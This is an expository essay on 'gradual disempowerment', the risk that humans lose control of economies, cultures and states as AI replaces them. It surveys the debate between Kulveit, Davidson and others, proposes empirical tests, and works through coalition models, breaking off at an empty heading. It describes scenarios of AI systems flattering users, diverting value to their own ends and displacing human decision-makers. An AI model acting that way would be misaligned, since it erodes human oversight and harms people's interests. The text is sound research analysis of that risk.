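# Gradual disempowerment as a research program: measures, tests and interventions

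## What gradual disempowerment means and what a research program needs

Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of human influence over economies, cultures and states as artificial intelligence (AI) takes over the roles people play in them. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues named the idea in January 2025 in their paper *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argued that people could permanently lose control of their civilization even if AI improved only in small steps and no AI system ever tried to seize power. They called this outcome an existential catastrophe, a term that covers human extinction and any other irreversible loss of humanity's prospects.

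In July 2025 a shorter version appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main academic meetings. It is a position paper, which argues for a view and need not report new results, titled "Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment" (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). Both versions are arguments about incentives, and neither contains an experiment or new data.

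### How the scenario differs from a takeover

Most earlier work on catastrophic AI risk concerns a sudden loss of control. In the standard story, an AI system is misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. It may hide this for a while, and then it acts abruptly to gain an irreversible advantage. Researchers who worry about this story know roughly what to look for, so they test whether models deceive people, can operate on their own, and have dangerous abilities.

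Gradual disempowerment can happen without any such event. A company replaces its accountants with software because the software is cheaper. A ministry does the same with its caseworkers, and a lonely person finds a chatbot easier company than the neighbors. Each of these choices may be sensible, and each AI system may do exactly what its user asked. The harm comes from the combined effect of the choices, so Kulveit and colleagues hold that methods for aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough. If they are right, an evaluator could find nothing wrong with any model on the market and still miss the problem.

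Gradual disempowerment also differs from a concentration of power, in which a few people gain control while most others lose it. In the 2025 argument, even the people at the top face pressure to hand their decisions to AI.

### The argument in order

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments, markets and cultures today mostly produce outcomes that people want, or can at least live with, for two reasons. First, people steer these systems on purpose, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy. Second, the systems depend on people, since a state needs taxpayers and officials, and a firm needs workers. An institution that needs people has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content, whether or not anyone in charge cares about them.

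Implicit alignment is the tendency of institutions to serve people because they depend on people's work, taxes and participation. For example, a hospital that cannot find enough nurses offers better shifts because it needs nurses and they can leave. This happens without a vote, and the manager need not be kind. Kulveit and colleagues add that the importance of this dependence is hard to recognize because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

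AI could remove the dependence. If machines do most labor and thinking better or more cheaply than people, institutions lose their practical reason to look after people. In the clearest example from the 2025 argument, a state that lives mainly on taxes from AI profits rather than its citizens' labor has little incentive to ensure that they are represented. Deliberate control suffers as well. Citizens can still vote, but the state may have AI tools that shape culture and behavior more than any earlier government could, which may make it harder for citizens to organize.

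Some institutions already reward outcomes that are bad for people, and the paper predicts that AI will make those outcomes worse by following the existing incentives more effectively. For example, a media company may earn money from attention, whatever the effect on its audience. Better software for capturing attention would widen the gap between what the company does and what its audience would want on reflection.

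Competition then penalizes anyone who holds back. An employer who keeps human staff out of loyalty pays more than a rival who does not, and so does a government that insists on human officials while its neighbors automate. Kulveit and colleagues expect decision-makers at every level to face this pressure, and those who resist it to lose their place to those who give in. But competition is only part of their argument. Douglas (2025) made this point a few months later in *Gradual disempowerment concrete research projects*, a list of follow-up work, in response to readers who had taken Kulveit and colleagues' paper to be mainly about competitive dynamics. Douglas argued that societies already contain many influence-seeking patterns, and that a technology can make people self-destructive without giving anyone a competitive advantage, as certain drugs do. People who think competition is the whole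 problem may also think that fixing competition would be a full solution.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that people could notice the process and still fail to stop it, because losses in one system weaken resistance in the others. For example, citizens may try to protect their economic position through law and public opinion. Companies that gain from replacing people have a motive to influence both, and more money to do so as they grow richer. If they succeed, they become richer still. The same pressure therefore reaches the economy, the state and culture, so none of them can serve as an independent check on the others.

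Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that many institutions in history treated people terribly. But they argue that even the worst regimes relied on human beings, which gave people some influence over them and caused the regimes to collapse eventually if they failed to meet basic human needs. On this view, full automation would remove a constraint that has applied to every society so far.

Two terms distinguish how far people might fall. Relative disempowerment means that people's share of influence shrinks, though they may be prosperous. For example, someone who goes from owning half of a small family firm to owning one percent of a huge one is much richer but has little say in the firm's decisions. Absolute disempowerment means that people can no longer secure their basic needs. A pensioner on a fixed income may come close to it in a city where rents keep rising, until the pension no longer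 covers both housing and food. This can happen without anyone attacking the pensioner, because other bidders can pay more for the same space.

In the 2025 argument, relative disempowerment comes first and absolute disempowerment may follow. People first lose their say, and later they may lose the means to live, because human life takes a great deal of land, energy and other resources. The second stage does not follow automatically from the first. Ordinary welfare statistics would show hunger and homelessness, but governments may not now collect any statistic that would show a loss of influence among comfortable people.

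*Position* surveys some proposals for slowing or averting the process, then states that "no one has a concrete plausible plan for stopping gradual human disempowerment". Its summary for general readers on the conference's website repeats the admission almost word for word, and the authors' website still carried the statement in October 2026.

### What turns a warning into a research program

Kulveit and colleagues called for research, including attempts to estimate the degree of disempowerment and to protect human influence. But their own contribution, as Douglas put it in a May 2025 post, "was mostly about how things might go wrong". The post lists many projects, including indicators, historical parallels, simulations of whole societies made up of AI agents, and a clearer account of what a good outcome would look like. Douglas called the work on indicators the project "I most wish I could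 personally do", but admitted to making no effort to do it.

Philosophers of science use "research program" to mean more than a list of projects. The standard account comes from Imre Lakatos, whose radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience* (1973) proposed judging whole programs rather than single hypotheses. Each program has a hard core of central claims, which its members refuse to give up. It also has a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses, the more detailed assumptions that connect the core to observations. When a prediction fails, researchers adjust the belt and keep the core.

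Stubbornness of this kind is normal in good science. When a planet strayed from its calculated path, Newton's followers kept the law of gravitation and checked their assumptions about the atmosphere, or looked for another planet whose pull might explain the deviation. Lakatos thought they were right. He differed here from Karl Popper, who held that a scientist must be ready to say in advance which observation would refute a theory. By Lakatos's standard, a research program may continue for a long time despite failed predictions.

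Lakatos called a research program progressive if it predicts new facts. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory and observations of a short stretch of a comet's path to calculate when and where the comet would return, and in Lakatos's telling it did so seventy-two years later. In a degenerating program, people devise theories only to accommodate facts already known. Lakatos's example was Marxism, which had made bold predictions, including that the working class would grow poorer and that the first socialist revolution would come in the most industrially developed society. Both predictions failed, and Marxists explained each failure after the event.

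According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), each new version of the theory in a progressive research program must predict something its predecessor did not, and some of those predictions must come true. A prediction does not count as novel if it also follows from rival theories or common sense. Programs can be more or less progressive, and one that decays may later recover.

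The hard core of a research program on gradual disempowerment would be the claim that institutions serve people largely because they need people, and that AI can end that need. This claim alone implies no date or quantity, so two people could accept it and still disagree about everything they expect to see in the next ten years. To get a prediction, someone has to add how a specific institution will change as a specific kind of dependence falls.

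Suppose a researcher proposes that governments respond less to voters as taxes on wages shrink as a share of revenue, but in some country the share falls and the government remains just as responsive. The researcher may answer that constitutions keep governments responsive for a generation after the incentive has gone. Lakatos would allow that answer. He would count it as progress if the amended theory made a further prediction that proved correct, perhaps that countries with weaker courts will become less responsive first. If the researcher only lengthens the expected delay each time the predicted decline doesn't occur, the program is degenerating.

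To earn credit of its own, the program has to predict something that other views of AI do not, which is harder than it looks. Widespread job losses would fit the 2025 argument, but many people who have never heard of that argument also expect AI to cause them. Other accounts of AI risk could explain the same evidence. Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, suspects that the paths the paper describes still rely on misaligned AI. One reader who commented on the post announcing *Gradual Disempowerment* thought that power would more likely end up with a few humans, or with plainly misaligned systems, than slip away from everyone.

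A society is also harder to predict than a comet, because people who hear a warning may act on it and prevent what it predicted. Jedlička (2026) makes a similar objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that gradual scenarios model only feedback that reinforces the danger and leave out the conflict and organized resistance that large technological changes tend to provoke. This is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss resistance and give reasons to expect it to fail. But they do not say under what conditions it would succeed, so a defender of their view can describe any reversal as a temporary pause in disempowerment.

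Conditional claims avoid this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives as a model the economist Thomas Piketty's theory that inequality under capitalism is likely to grow unless something unexpected happens or people decide to act. Such a theory does not try to predict the large course of history, which Lakatos probably thought was impossible. Researchers can examine the link between cause and effect in cases where nobody intervened, then ask what difference an intervention made elsewhere. Douglas describes the original argument in similar terms, as an exercise in holding all the other AI problems fixed and rolling one dynamic forward. In the real world those other problems will change too, so any actual test will be messier than the thought experiment.

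### Four tests

Research on gradual disempowerment must therefore meet four tests: observations can refute its claims, its measures are valid, the effects of its interventions can be estimated, and later work builds on earlier work.

At least at first, a failed test counts against the belt of auxiliary claims and leaves the core intact. It is therefore reasonable to ask that each causal claim come with a result that would count against it, stated before anyone looks. Asking for one observation that would refute the whole theory would be too much, since Newton's theory would have failed that demand too. Some careful readers have found even the theory's general outline hard to pin down. In the discussion under Douglas's list, one reported being unable to hold in mind a coherent model that both made sense and matched what the paper claims. A theory this unclear is hard to refute because readers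 can't be sure what it rules out.

The program next needs valid measures. Astronomers could agree on where Halley's comet was, but no instrument directly measures how much influence people have over their government. Researchers must therefore rely on indicators, which are observable quantities that stand in for something they cannot observe directly. An indicator's construct validity is the degree to which it measures what it is said to measure. Voter turnout, for example, could stay high for decades while the decisions that matter move to places where elections have no effect. A researcher who tracked turnout alone would wrongly conclude that people had kept their influence.

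Lakatos's account has no equivalent of the test for interventions, because astronomers did not need to do anything about the comet. A program that starts from a warning does need to act, and given the admission that nobody has a plan, developing one is its most urgent task. The effect of a policy is estimable when researchers can compare what happened under it with a credible estimate of what would have happened without it. A wise proposal may still fail this test if it would apply everywhere at once or if its benefits would appear only after the damage was irreversible.

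The last test follows from Lakatos's decision to judge a sequence of theories, each with more content than the one before. Building such a sequence takes cumulative work, in which researchers reuse earlier measures, test earlier results and correct errors. A hundred essays that each restate the 2025 argument and add an opinion would not add to knowledge, even if they drew attention to the problem. Gradual disempowerment has already had a fair amount of attention. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026) brought the idea to a general audience in October 2026, with one researcher calling it "a civilization-scale problem".

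It is also too early to judge the program harshly. Lakatos advised treating "budding programmes leniently" because a program may need decades before its predictions begin to succeed, and in December 2026 this one was less than two years old. Its founders did try to recruit others. Douglas promised to comment on the first ten one-page research plans anyone sent in, and according to a later note on the post, seven had arrived.

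## The causal claims and the observations that would test them

The argument for gradual disempowerment consists of five causal claims. When AI takes over most work, people lose economic influence. When AI takes over the making of culture, they lose cultural influence. States stop depending on their citizens. Each loss makes the others worse, and eventually nobody can reverse the process. A critic can accept some of these claims and reject others, so each needs its own test, and the test is useful only if proponents and critics expect different results.

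Most of the detailed debate took place in blog posts and their comments, where Kulveit and other co-authors answered critics. The most thorough critic is Tom Davidson, who has also studied how a small group might use AI to stage a coup. He describes his post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* as very rough notes from a couple of days' work, and the replies are no more formal. Both sides offered arguments and analogies but no measurements, so any test of the causal links is still only a proposal.

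### The economy

Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence over the economy as AI replaces their labor. Workers can influence it by quitting, striking or choosing which products to spend their wages on, and they lose these options when nobody needs their labor.

Davidson agrees that people would stop earning wages but denies that humanity as a whole would lose economic power, because people would still own the capital (companies, land, data centers and other assets that produce income). If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems earn wages, competition may push those wages down to the cost of the computing power they run on, leaving them nothing to save. If they earn more than that, governments can tax the income heavily and distribute the revenue to people.

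A small example shows how this affects the obvious indicator, labor's share of income. Imagine an island of 100 people with a total income of $10 million a year. Wages make up 60% of this, and everyone earns the same wage of $60,000. The other 40% goes to ten islanders who own all the capital. After AI arrives, total income grows tenfold to $100 million, and labor's share falls to 5%. Everyone now earns a wage of $50,000, and each of the ten owners also receives $9.5 million from capital.

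People still receive all of the island's income, but the share going to the 90 islanders without capital has fallen from 54% to 4.5%. If prices have not changed much, these 90 live almost as well as before, but they have very little influence as customers. This is relative disempowerment for most people and a concentration of power in the other ten.

Suppose instead that all 100 islanders owned equal shares of the capital. Each would receive $1 million a year, and labor's share would still be 5%. Or suppose that the ten owners leave everything to AI managers, which spend $40 million a year on things that will never benefit any islander, such as computing capacity that serves only other AI systems. On paper the owners still receive their income, and labor's share is again 5%. A 5% labor share is therefore consistent with broad prosperity, rule by ten families, and an economy that everyone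 is losing control of. Today's figures on wages and jobs can't distinguish these cases either.

The share of spending that benefits no person would separate the last case from the other two. If *Y* is total spending, *C* is what people consume, including public services, and *I* is investment that later raises their consumption, then the share is

*u* = 1 − (*C* + *I*) / *Y*

In the first two cases *u* is zero, and in the third it is 40%. Gradual disempowerment predicts that *u* will rise as labor's share falls. If Davidson is right, *u* should stay close to zero however far labor's share falls, at least while AI systems do what their owners want.

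Measuring *I* is the hard part, because national accounts record a data center as investment whether or not anyone ever benefits from it. In the discussion under Davidson's notes, one of the paper's authors pointed out that AI systems would have many ways to make consumption, trade, employment and capital spending hard to tell apart. Davidson called this a distinctive way for an economy to shift toward what AI systems prefer, and one that would also escape taxation. Statisticians would have to wait to see whether people's consumption followed the investment, which could take a decade. Auditors could get a rougher answer sooner by trying to trace each purchase in a random sample of corporate purchases to a person who benefited.

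Kulveit raises the separate problem that ownership may not last. Property rights, taxes and welfare payments all exist because states enforce them, so people who live on capital or benefits depend more on the state than people who live on wages. Davidson asked why, since everyone's income already depends on the state. A co-author answered that a worker who loses their savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. This seems right to me as far as it goes, but it makes the economic argument depend on the claim about states.

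Nominal ownership can also outlast control. Kulveit's example is His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority, which descends from offices that collected customs for the king around the 13th century. The king once had a large say in those taxes and could spend the money. The authority still collects in the king's name, but the king no longer decides what happens to the revenue. Researchers could look for the same gap in companies by recording how often shareholders vote to change how a company uses AI and how often the company then makes the change.

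Another of the authors' replies ends up supporting Davidson's view. A co-author noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in the AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, so good financial advice from an AI would not have let them share in the gains. Another participant objected that such rules restrict AI systems at least as much as people. Wealth would probably concentrate among the people with access, as Davidson expects.

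### Culture

Davidson concedes more about culture. In the past, a culture that made its members unproductive, or killed them, tended to die out. Davidson agrees with Kulveit and colleagues that this limit disappears once nobody needs human labor, which leaves room for much stranger and more harmful ideas to spread.

Davidson expects people to remain the paying audience. AI may write most songs and run most news channels, but if people hold the money, producers have to make what people will pay for. Some products will exploit psychological weaknesses, as some apps do now. Davidson expects that the people they harm will visibly do badly and lose status, and that others will copy those who are doing well.

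Kulveit replies that this treats people's tastes as fixed in advance, when culture largely forms them. Whoever produces most of the culture can therefore shape what the audience wants to buy. Kulveit points to anonymous accounts, run by people in India and Pakistan, that influence right-wing political discussion in the United States. Kulveit thinks these accounts affect Elon Musk's views, although Musk is more than ten million times richer than the people who run them. Davidson answers that the ideas that were bad for Musk have generally reduced his influence, which is the correction one would hope for. Davidson also notes that people would own the AI systems that produce culture. A co-author is unimpressed, because people already own the companies that produce clickbait.

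David Duvenaud, another of the paper's authors, takes the argument further in an interview with Rob Wiblin, warning that culture is becoming an independent replicator. He means that ideas spread because they are good at spreading, whether or not they help the people who hold them. Ideas that pass mostly between machines could spread without appealing to people.

One reader of Davidson's notes offered a historical comparison that suggests an experiment. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire despite his hostility to its privileges, because few writers were as witty and none of the wittiest supported the court. AI could make witty writing cheap to produce. Suppose groups that favor human control pay for 1% of all AI-made content and their opponents pay for the other 99%. If 1% is enough to make content about as engaging as it can be, the opponents gain little from spending more, and people can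 choose the side they find more appealing.

Whether this is right depends on how much more persuasive a message becomes as its producer uses more computing power. Researchers could show randomly chosen people arguments that AI systems made with one, ten or a hundred units of computing power, then measure how far opinions moved and whether the change lasted. If the effect levels off early, the audience in Davidson's argument keeps much of its power, but if it keeps climbing, control of production matters more, as Kulveit argues. Current systems are enough for this experiment, though it would not show what much stronger ones could do.

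Davidson's claim about copying needs a longer study. Researchers could follow groups of friends for several years after some of them start using an AI companion heavily. Davidson would expect the others to avoid the product if the heavy users visibly suffer. If the others take it up anyway, even while saying they would rather not, the audience is failing to correct the market.

### The state

Davidson accepts that governments may pay less attention to citizens whose work they no longer need, but asks why the few dozen people who lead the most powerful states and AI companies would compete so fiercely that they lost control themselves. If these leaders have solved alignment, they can ask truthful AI advisers where their choices are leading.

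They could also cooperate. Davidson compares their position to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating in any single round. Cooperation can last because players can punish cheating in later rounds. Davidson thinks cooperation would be fairly easy with so few players and with AI to help them reach agreements.

Kulveit thinks this picture of power is wrong even today, because the person nominally in charge of a state or a large corporation often serves it more than they control it. AI will make this worse if it serves the institution. If a government's AI systems serve the state in general, for example, no particular person directs them, and officials approve whatever reaches their desks. If the systems instead serve the president personally, a republic is turning into a dictatorship, and Kulveit expects citizens and the rest of the state to fight it.

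Davidson was not persuaded. He argued that if officeholders can foresee this, they can change the AI systems' goals, and that a system that really served the state should pursue the state's formal goals, which include protecting its people.

Kulveit again used the British monarchy as an example, since the government still does much of its work in the king's name. A reader objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II was overthrown. Later monarchs gave up their remaining power with those examples in mind. Given this history, the monarchy is poor evidence that rulers lose power without a visible struggle, though it does show that a title can survive the loss of power.

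A co-author gave a better reply, arguing that leaders might understand the bargain and accept it. A leader could choose to be rich and powerful for a hundred years and let an AI system take over afterward. Truthful advice would not prevent this, because the leader has no false belief to correct. Each leader who accepts also puts pressure on the others, who need power in the short term to have any say later. Another participant asked why political leaders so often appoint or listen to bad advisers now. Davidson conceded that AI advisers might warn clearly about mass death but less clearly about a future that is merely much worse than it could have been.

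Auditors could plant errors to test whether officials still scrutinize AI recommendations. With a minister's consent, they would alter a random sample of AI-drafted decisions so that each contradicted the minister's stated policy, then count how many the ministry caught before they took effect. They would also check whether an order to reverse a decision changed what the ministry did. Counting how often officials overrule AI recommendations would be less informative, because a low number could mean that the advice is good or that the officials have stopped thinking about it. If Davidson is right, leaders with better AI advisers should catch more of the planted errors. If Kulveit is right, they should catch fewer as delegation grows, or catch them and find that ordering a reversal changes little.

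The auditors would need a baseline from before the ministry adopted AI. If leaders had always caught only half of the planted errors, catching half now would be little evidence that AI had weakened their oversight. The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?*, asks when humans were ever in control. Ministers missed errors when human officials drafted everything, and even a large majority of citizens can't quickly force a company to switch off a data center.

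The planted errors would show whether leaders keep control, but not whether governments still serve everyone else. The nearest existing comparison for the second question is with states that rely on oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens' taxes.

### Reinforcement between the three

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economic, cultural and political losses feed one another. Davidson asks why the same connections would not protect people, who start with wealth, cultural influence and political rights and can use each to defend the others. A co-author agreed that the connections could work that way but thought they could easily work the other way too. The co-author worried most that people would come to believe they should hand as much power as possible to AI, as quickly as possible. Davidson granted that ordinary competition could spread such a belief before people had lost any economic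 power.

The size and direction of the three systems' effects on each other therefore matter, as well as whether those effects exist. Suppose that a 10% loss of economic influence leads to a 5% loss of political influence, which leads to a further economic loss of 2.5%. Each round of economic loss is a quarter the size of the one before, so the total comes to 10 / (1 − 0.25), or about 13.3%. The feedback increases the loss, but the total levels off. For the loss to keep growing, each round would have to be at least as large as the last. If people instead respond to political losses by regaining economic influence, so that each round offsets a quarter of the one before, the total economic loss is only 10 / (1 + 0.25), or 8%.

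Jedlička expects resistance of this kind, and objects that the scenario treats technology as the main force and people as material it acts on. People respond to what they believe about a technology, whatever its actual effects. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if its finances were sound. Fear of AI could likewise produce strikes, bans or new political parties well before AI has replaced most workers. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity", a sudden social change caused by the expectation of advanced AI. People may also react against AI because they feel it threatens their freedom, or become attached to it and defend it.

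Kulveit and colleagues expect countries that restrict AI to fall behind their competitors and then drop the restrictions. Jedlička expects countries to diverge, with some reversing course. Researchers could list the laws that reserve certain jobs or decisions for people, then check after ten years which ones had survived in countries whose neighbors had no such law. If most had survived and still had an effect, that would count against Kulveit and colleagues' account. Jedlička's account needs to predict where trends will branch, reverse or jump, because otherwise it is compatible with almost any outcome.

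Cowen doubts the link for another reason. A lone individual has almost no bargaining power against a society that unites to oppose them, but societies rarely do this. Cowen sees no argument that AI systems would unite in this way either, and thinks that systems in China and the United States are unlikely to collude. Cowen therefore thinks lasting checks and balances are more likely.

Part of Cowen's objection does not apply, because Kulveit and colleagues don't assume collusion. A thousand companies can each dismiss their staff without consulting one another. But Cowen also offers an explanation for why weak individuals are usually safe, which is that the strong do not unite against them. Kulveit and colleagues would say it is because the strong need them. Retired people are a partial test of the two explanations, because they do little paid work and no coalition has formed against them.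 Many live comfortably, but they also vote, own property and have children who work, so their comfort does not show which explanation is right.

One of the paper's authors asked, in the comments on Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, whether problems that require cooperation get easier or harder as everyone becomes smarter together. The answer would bear on the whole dispute, but the author was not certain of it. If neighboring states in an arms race each had a highly capable AI diplomat, the diplomats might negotiate an end to the race. Or each might rush to make a binding threat before the others could, and the less capable ones might refuse any complicated deal for fear of a trap.

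Researchers can begin to test this now by having AI systems negotiate over the same disputes while raising the ability of all sides at once. More frequent and longer-lasting agreements would support Davidson. More failed talks or threats would support the authors. The results might not carry over to real states, but few other parts of the argument can be tested by experiment this soon.

### Irreversibility

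Kulveit and colleagues call the outcome an existential catastrophe because they think people could never regain their influence. Davidson finds it hard to see why the loss would be permanent if the AI systems involved are not seeking power. He argues that nothing would be fighting to keep people out, and that everyone would have a very strong reason to act if they were all close to losing everything.

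Bales argues in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that the most radical forms of human disempowerment would require AI systems to become extremely powerful, and he considers the case for expecting this speculative. Predicting that people will lose influence for a few decades requires assuming much less than predicting that they will lose it forever.

In one reply, a co-author observed that cooperation creates gains but no obviously fair way to divide them, so negotiators who all want a deal may still fail to reach one. In another exchange, about the speed of cultural change, Davidson noted that cultures often change radically because older generations die, and that this would happen less if people lived much longer. The reply was that older people mostly lose influence well before they die, as they stop working and lose touch. On this view, AI could cause nearly everyone to lose influence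 in the same way.

Researchers can measure how hard it is to reverse a particular step, although they can't observe that a loss is permanent until it is too late to use the information. Suppose a tax office hands its casework to AI. Each year it could choose one district at random and return the work to human staff for a month, recording the cost, the delays and the mistakes. If the exercise becomes more expensive each year, because experienced staff have left and the rules are now written for a machine, the office is getting closer to being unable to reverse the change. If the cost stays level, delegation there is easier to undo than Kulveit and colleagues fear. The exercise would measure only the practical obstacles. A company that profits from the system may also lobby to keep it, but would have little reason to do so over a one-month exercise.

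### Whether the hypothesis is distinct

Even if all five links held, gradual disempowerment might not be distinct from problems already known. Davidson thinks that its most convincing versions depend on misaligned AI or end with power concentrated among a few people. Davidson guesses, without a calculation, that scenarios in which all people lose control even though alignment has been solved are about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. A co-author replied that the scenario does not have to be as likely as a takeover or a coup to deserve attention, and Davidson amended the notes to reflect this.

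Much of the disagreement is about what "aligned" means. Kulveit uses it for a system that does what its developer wants and approves of, and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well. By this definition, an AI system that follows its developer's instructions to sell as many subscriptions as it can is aligned even if its customers end up worse off. If "aligned" instead means doing what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection, Kulveit agrees that gradual disempowerment requires misalignment. Davidson welcomed the clarification but still thought that alignment in the ordinary sense would make gradual disempowerment much less worrying.

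Davidson also tried to build the strongest version of the scenario. In it, about twenty leading AI companies compete across several rival blocs. Customers prefer AI that flatters them, so developers gradually stop offering systems that tell unwelcome truths. People come to accept that AI systems sometimes pursue their own aims. Eventually, anyone who wants to compete must use systems that divert more than 99% of the value they create to ends no person cares about. None of these systems has tried to seize power. Davidson found this scenario coherent and more convincing than expected, though still unlikely.

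This version depends on AI staying somewhat misaligned for a long time. Davidson doubts that it would, because millions of AIs could work on alignment, and they would probably either solve it or be so misaligned that the danger was an ordinary takeover. A co-author replied that companies might have a solution and not use it, because safer systems performed worse and customers would not accept the loss. Buyers' choices would test this once a developer offers two versions of a system, one with stronger safeguards and one with better performance. The co-author's argument requires most buyers to choose the better-performing one even when they understand the difference.

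Ryan Greenblatt, who works mainly on misalignment, was the reader who could not form a coherent model of the theory. In *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)* (2025), Greenblatt doubts that all humans would lose power but finds a large concentration of power quite plausible. Greenblatt thinks the problem would be mostly solved if everyone had a capable AI representative that looked after their interests. The representative could, for instance, warn shareholders that they were losing control of a company, or voters that they were losing control of a government.

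Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, accepts that such representatives would help somewhat. But states and corporations also pursue goals, and they would have AI too. In Kulveit's hypothetical example, people now hold 60% of the agency in the world, and corporations and states hold 20% each. These shares could change if everyone gets AI. A corporation's AI systems can share plans freely, while those that serve millions of separate people may struggle to agree. Researchers could study this on a small scale by giving the same AI model to both sides in disputes between customers and companies. If settlements moved in the companies' favor, equal access to AI would not be enough to protect individuals.

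Douglas, who denies that competition is the whole problem, proposes a thought experiment about which parts of it would remain under a single world government strong enough to regulate all competition. Officials would still build coalitions, flatter their superiors and buy votes. The closest real cases are institutions without rivals, such as a land registry or a monopoly water company. If people lose influence over these as quickly as they do over firms in competitive markets, competition cannot be the whole explanation.

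Matthew Barnett argued, in a comment on the January 2025 announcement by Kulveit and colleagues, that gradual and peaceful disempowerment could be a good thing. His example was the aristocracy, which lost relative power during the Industrial Revolution, though many aristocrats did not become worse off and most other people gained. He added that AI systems may also have interests that matter morally. In an April 2024 comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, he had already complained that "disempowerment" was too vague, because it could describe a world in which people receive less than 1% of all income and still live very well.

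No observation can show whether that world would be good, and Douglas treats the question as a moral one outside the paper's scope. But Barnett's optimism also depends on a factual claim, that people could live on legally protected property, much as retired people do now. Another commenter replied that this works only if people's investments grow as fast as those of AI systems. Suppose that AI systems can own property and start with 1% of all capital. If their holdings grow by 10% a year and people's by 5%, AI systems will own half of all capital after about 99 years. If both grow at the same rate, the AI systems' share will stay at 1%. The gap between the two rates would be easy to measure if AI systems ever held property in their own name.

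Misalignment, concentration of power and gradual disempowerment could each leave ordinary people with less influence. Only gradual disempowerment predicts that the people at the top will also lose control, even though their AI systems do what their operators ask. That loss of control would probably be among the last things to happen, so researchers will have to rely on earlier, less decisive signs.

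| Claim | What gradual disempowerment predicts | What rival accounts predict | When researchers could observe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People lose control of the economy | Spending that benefits no person rises as labor's share of income falls | Such spending stays near zero, and the owners of capital receive the gains | Up to a decade after labor's share falls |
| People lose control of culture | Extra spending on AI content keeps buying more influence | The effect levels off, and audiences avoid products that harm people | Now for experiments on persuasion; several years for changes in audiences |
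| Leaders lose control of the state | Leaders catch fewer planted errors, or their corrections change little | Leaders with better AI advisers catch more errors | Now, in agencies that use AI to draft decisions |
| Losses reinforce one another | Competition defeats restrictions on AI, and countries converge | Restrictions last in some places, and countries diverge | About ten years after countries adopt restrictions |
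| Smarter AI does not solve problems of cooperation | Negotiations fail as often or more often when all sides become more capable | Agreements become more common and last longer | Now in experiments; later between states |
| People cannot reverse the process | Returning work to people costs more each year | The cost stays level | Yearly, once an institution has automated; permanence itself only when it is too late |
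| The hypothesis is distinct | People at the top lose control while AI systems obey their operators | People at the top keep control, or the AI systems disobey | Probably late, after most people have lost influence |

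## Formal models of how people lose collective control

A formal model replaces words such as "influence" and "dependence" with quantities and rules for how they change. Readers can then check whether a conclusion follows, and sometimes find that it depends on an unnoticed assumption. But notation is of little use without a way to measure the quantities. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) define a gap between what AI systems can do and society's capacity to control them, but concede that neither quantity has an agreed measure. Without such measures, nobody can calculate the gap for a particular country or year.

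Three other, more specific models from 2026 deal with committees that admit AI members, skills that people stop practicing, and firms that choose between human and AI workers. Each formalizes part of the argument by Kulveit and colleagues, but none includes their claim that losses in the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another.

### Counting the groups that can decide

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into joint decisions. The report, written for the American policy research institute RAND, builds on the economist Kenneth Arrow's idea of a decisive coalition. A coalition is decisive if the whole group ranks one option above another whenever every member of the coalition does, whatever the others prefer (*Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters*,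 2023). A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any member would stop it from being decisive.

In this model, AI can reduce people's power when institutions remove people from decisions, include AI systems among the deciders, or let AI systems choose which options reach the people who decide (agenda control). Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking this loss of power with three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and their composition. RAND's summary describes these metrics in words, so the calculations below reconstruct them from the standard definitions and may differ from the report's own formulas.

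When five people decide by majority vote, any three of them form a minimal coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. If AI systems with full votes replace two of the people, one of the ten coalitions is still all human, six have two people and one AI system, and three have one person and two AI systems. The ten coalitions have 30 places in total, and people hold 18 of them, or 60%.

| AI members out of five | Minimal coalitions of people only | Mixed minimal coalitions | Minimal coalitions of AI only | People's share of places |
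|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 80% |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 60% |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 40% |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 20% |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0% |

Each replacement lowers people's share of places by 20 points, but their power falls less evenly. With two AI members, three people who agree can still overrule both. Once there are three AI members, they can decide everything without a person, and people need at least one AI vote to decide anything. Someone who tracked only the share would see it fall from 60% to 40% and could miss that people had lost their majority to the AI systems.

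The count also treats the members as independent. If the two AI members are copies of one model and always vote alike, the six coalitions containing only one of them never form. Of the four that remain, one consists of all three people, and the other three each combine both AI systems with one person. The people can then outvote the AI systems only if all three agree, and their share of places drops from 60% to 50%.

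Removing people without replacing them changes the number and size of minimal coalitions rather than their composition. If two of the original five people leave, any two of the remaining three form a minimal coalition. The number of minimal coalitions falls from ten to three, and their size falls from three to two. Because people still hold every place, measuring composition alone would not show that fewer people now decide.

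### The end state

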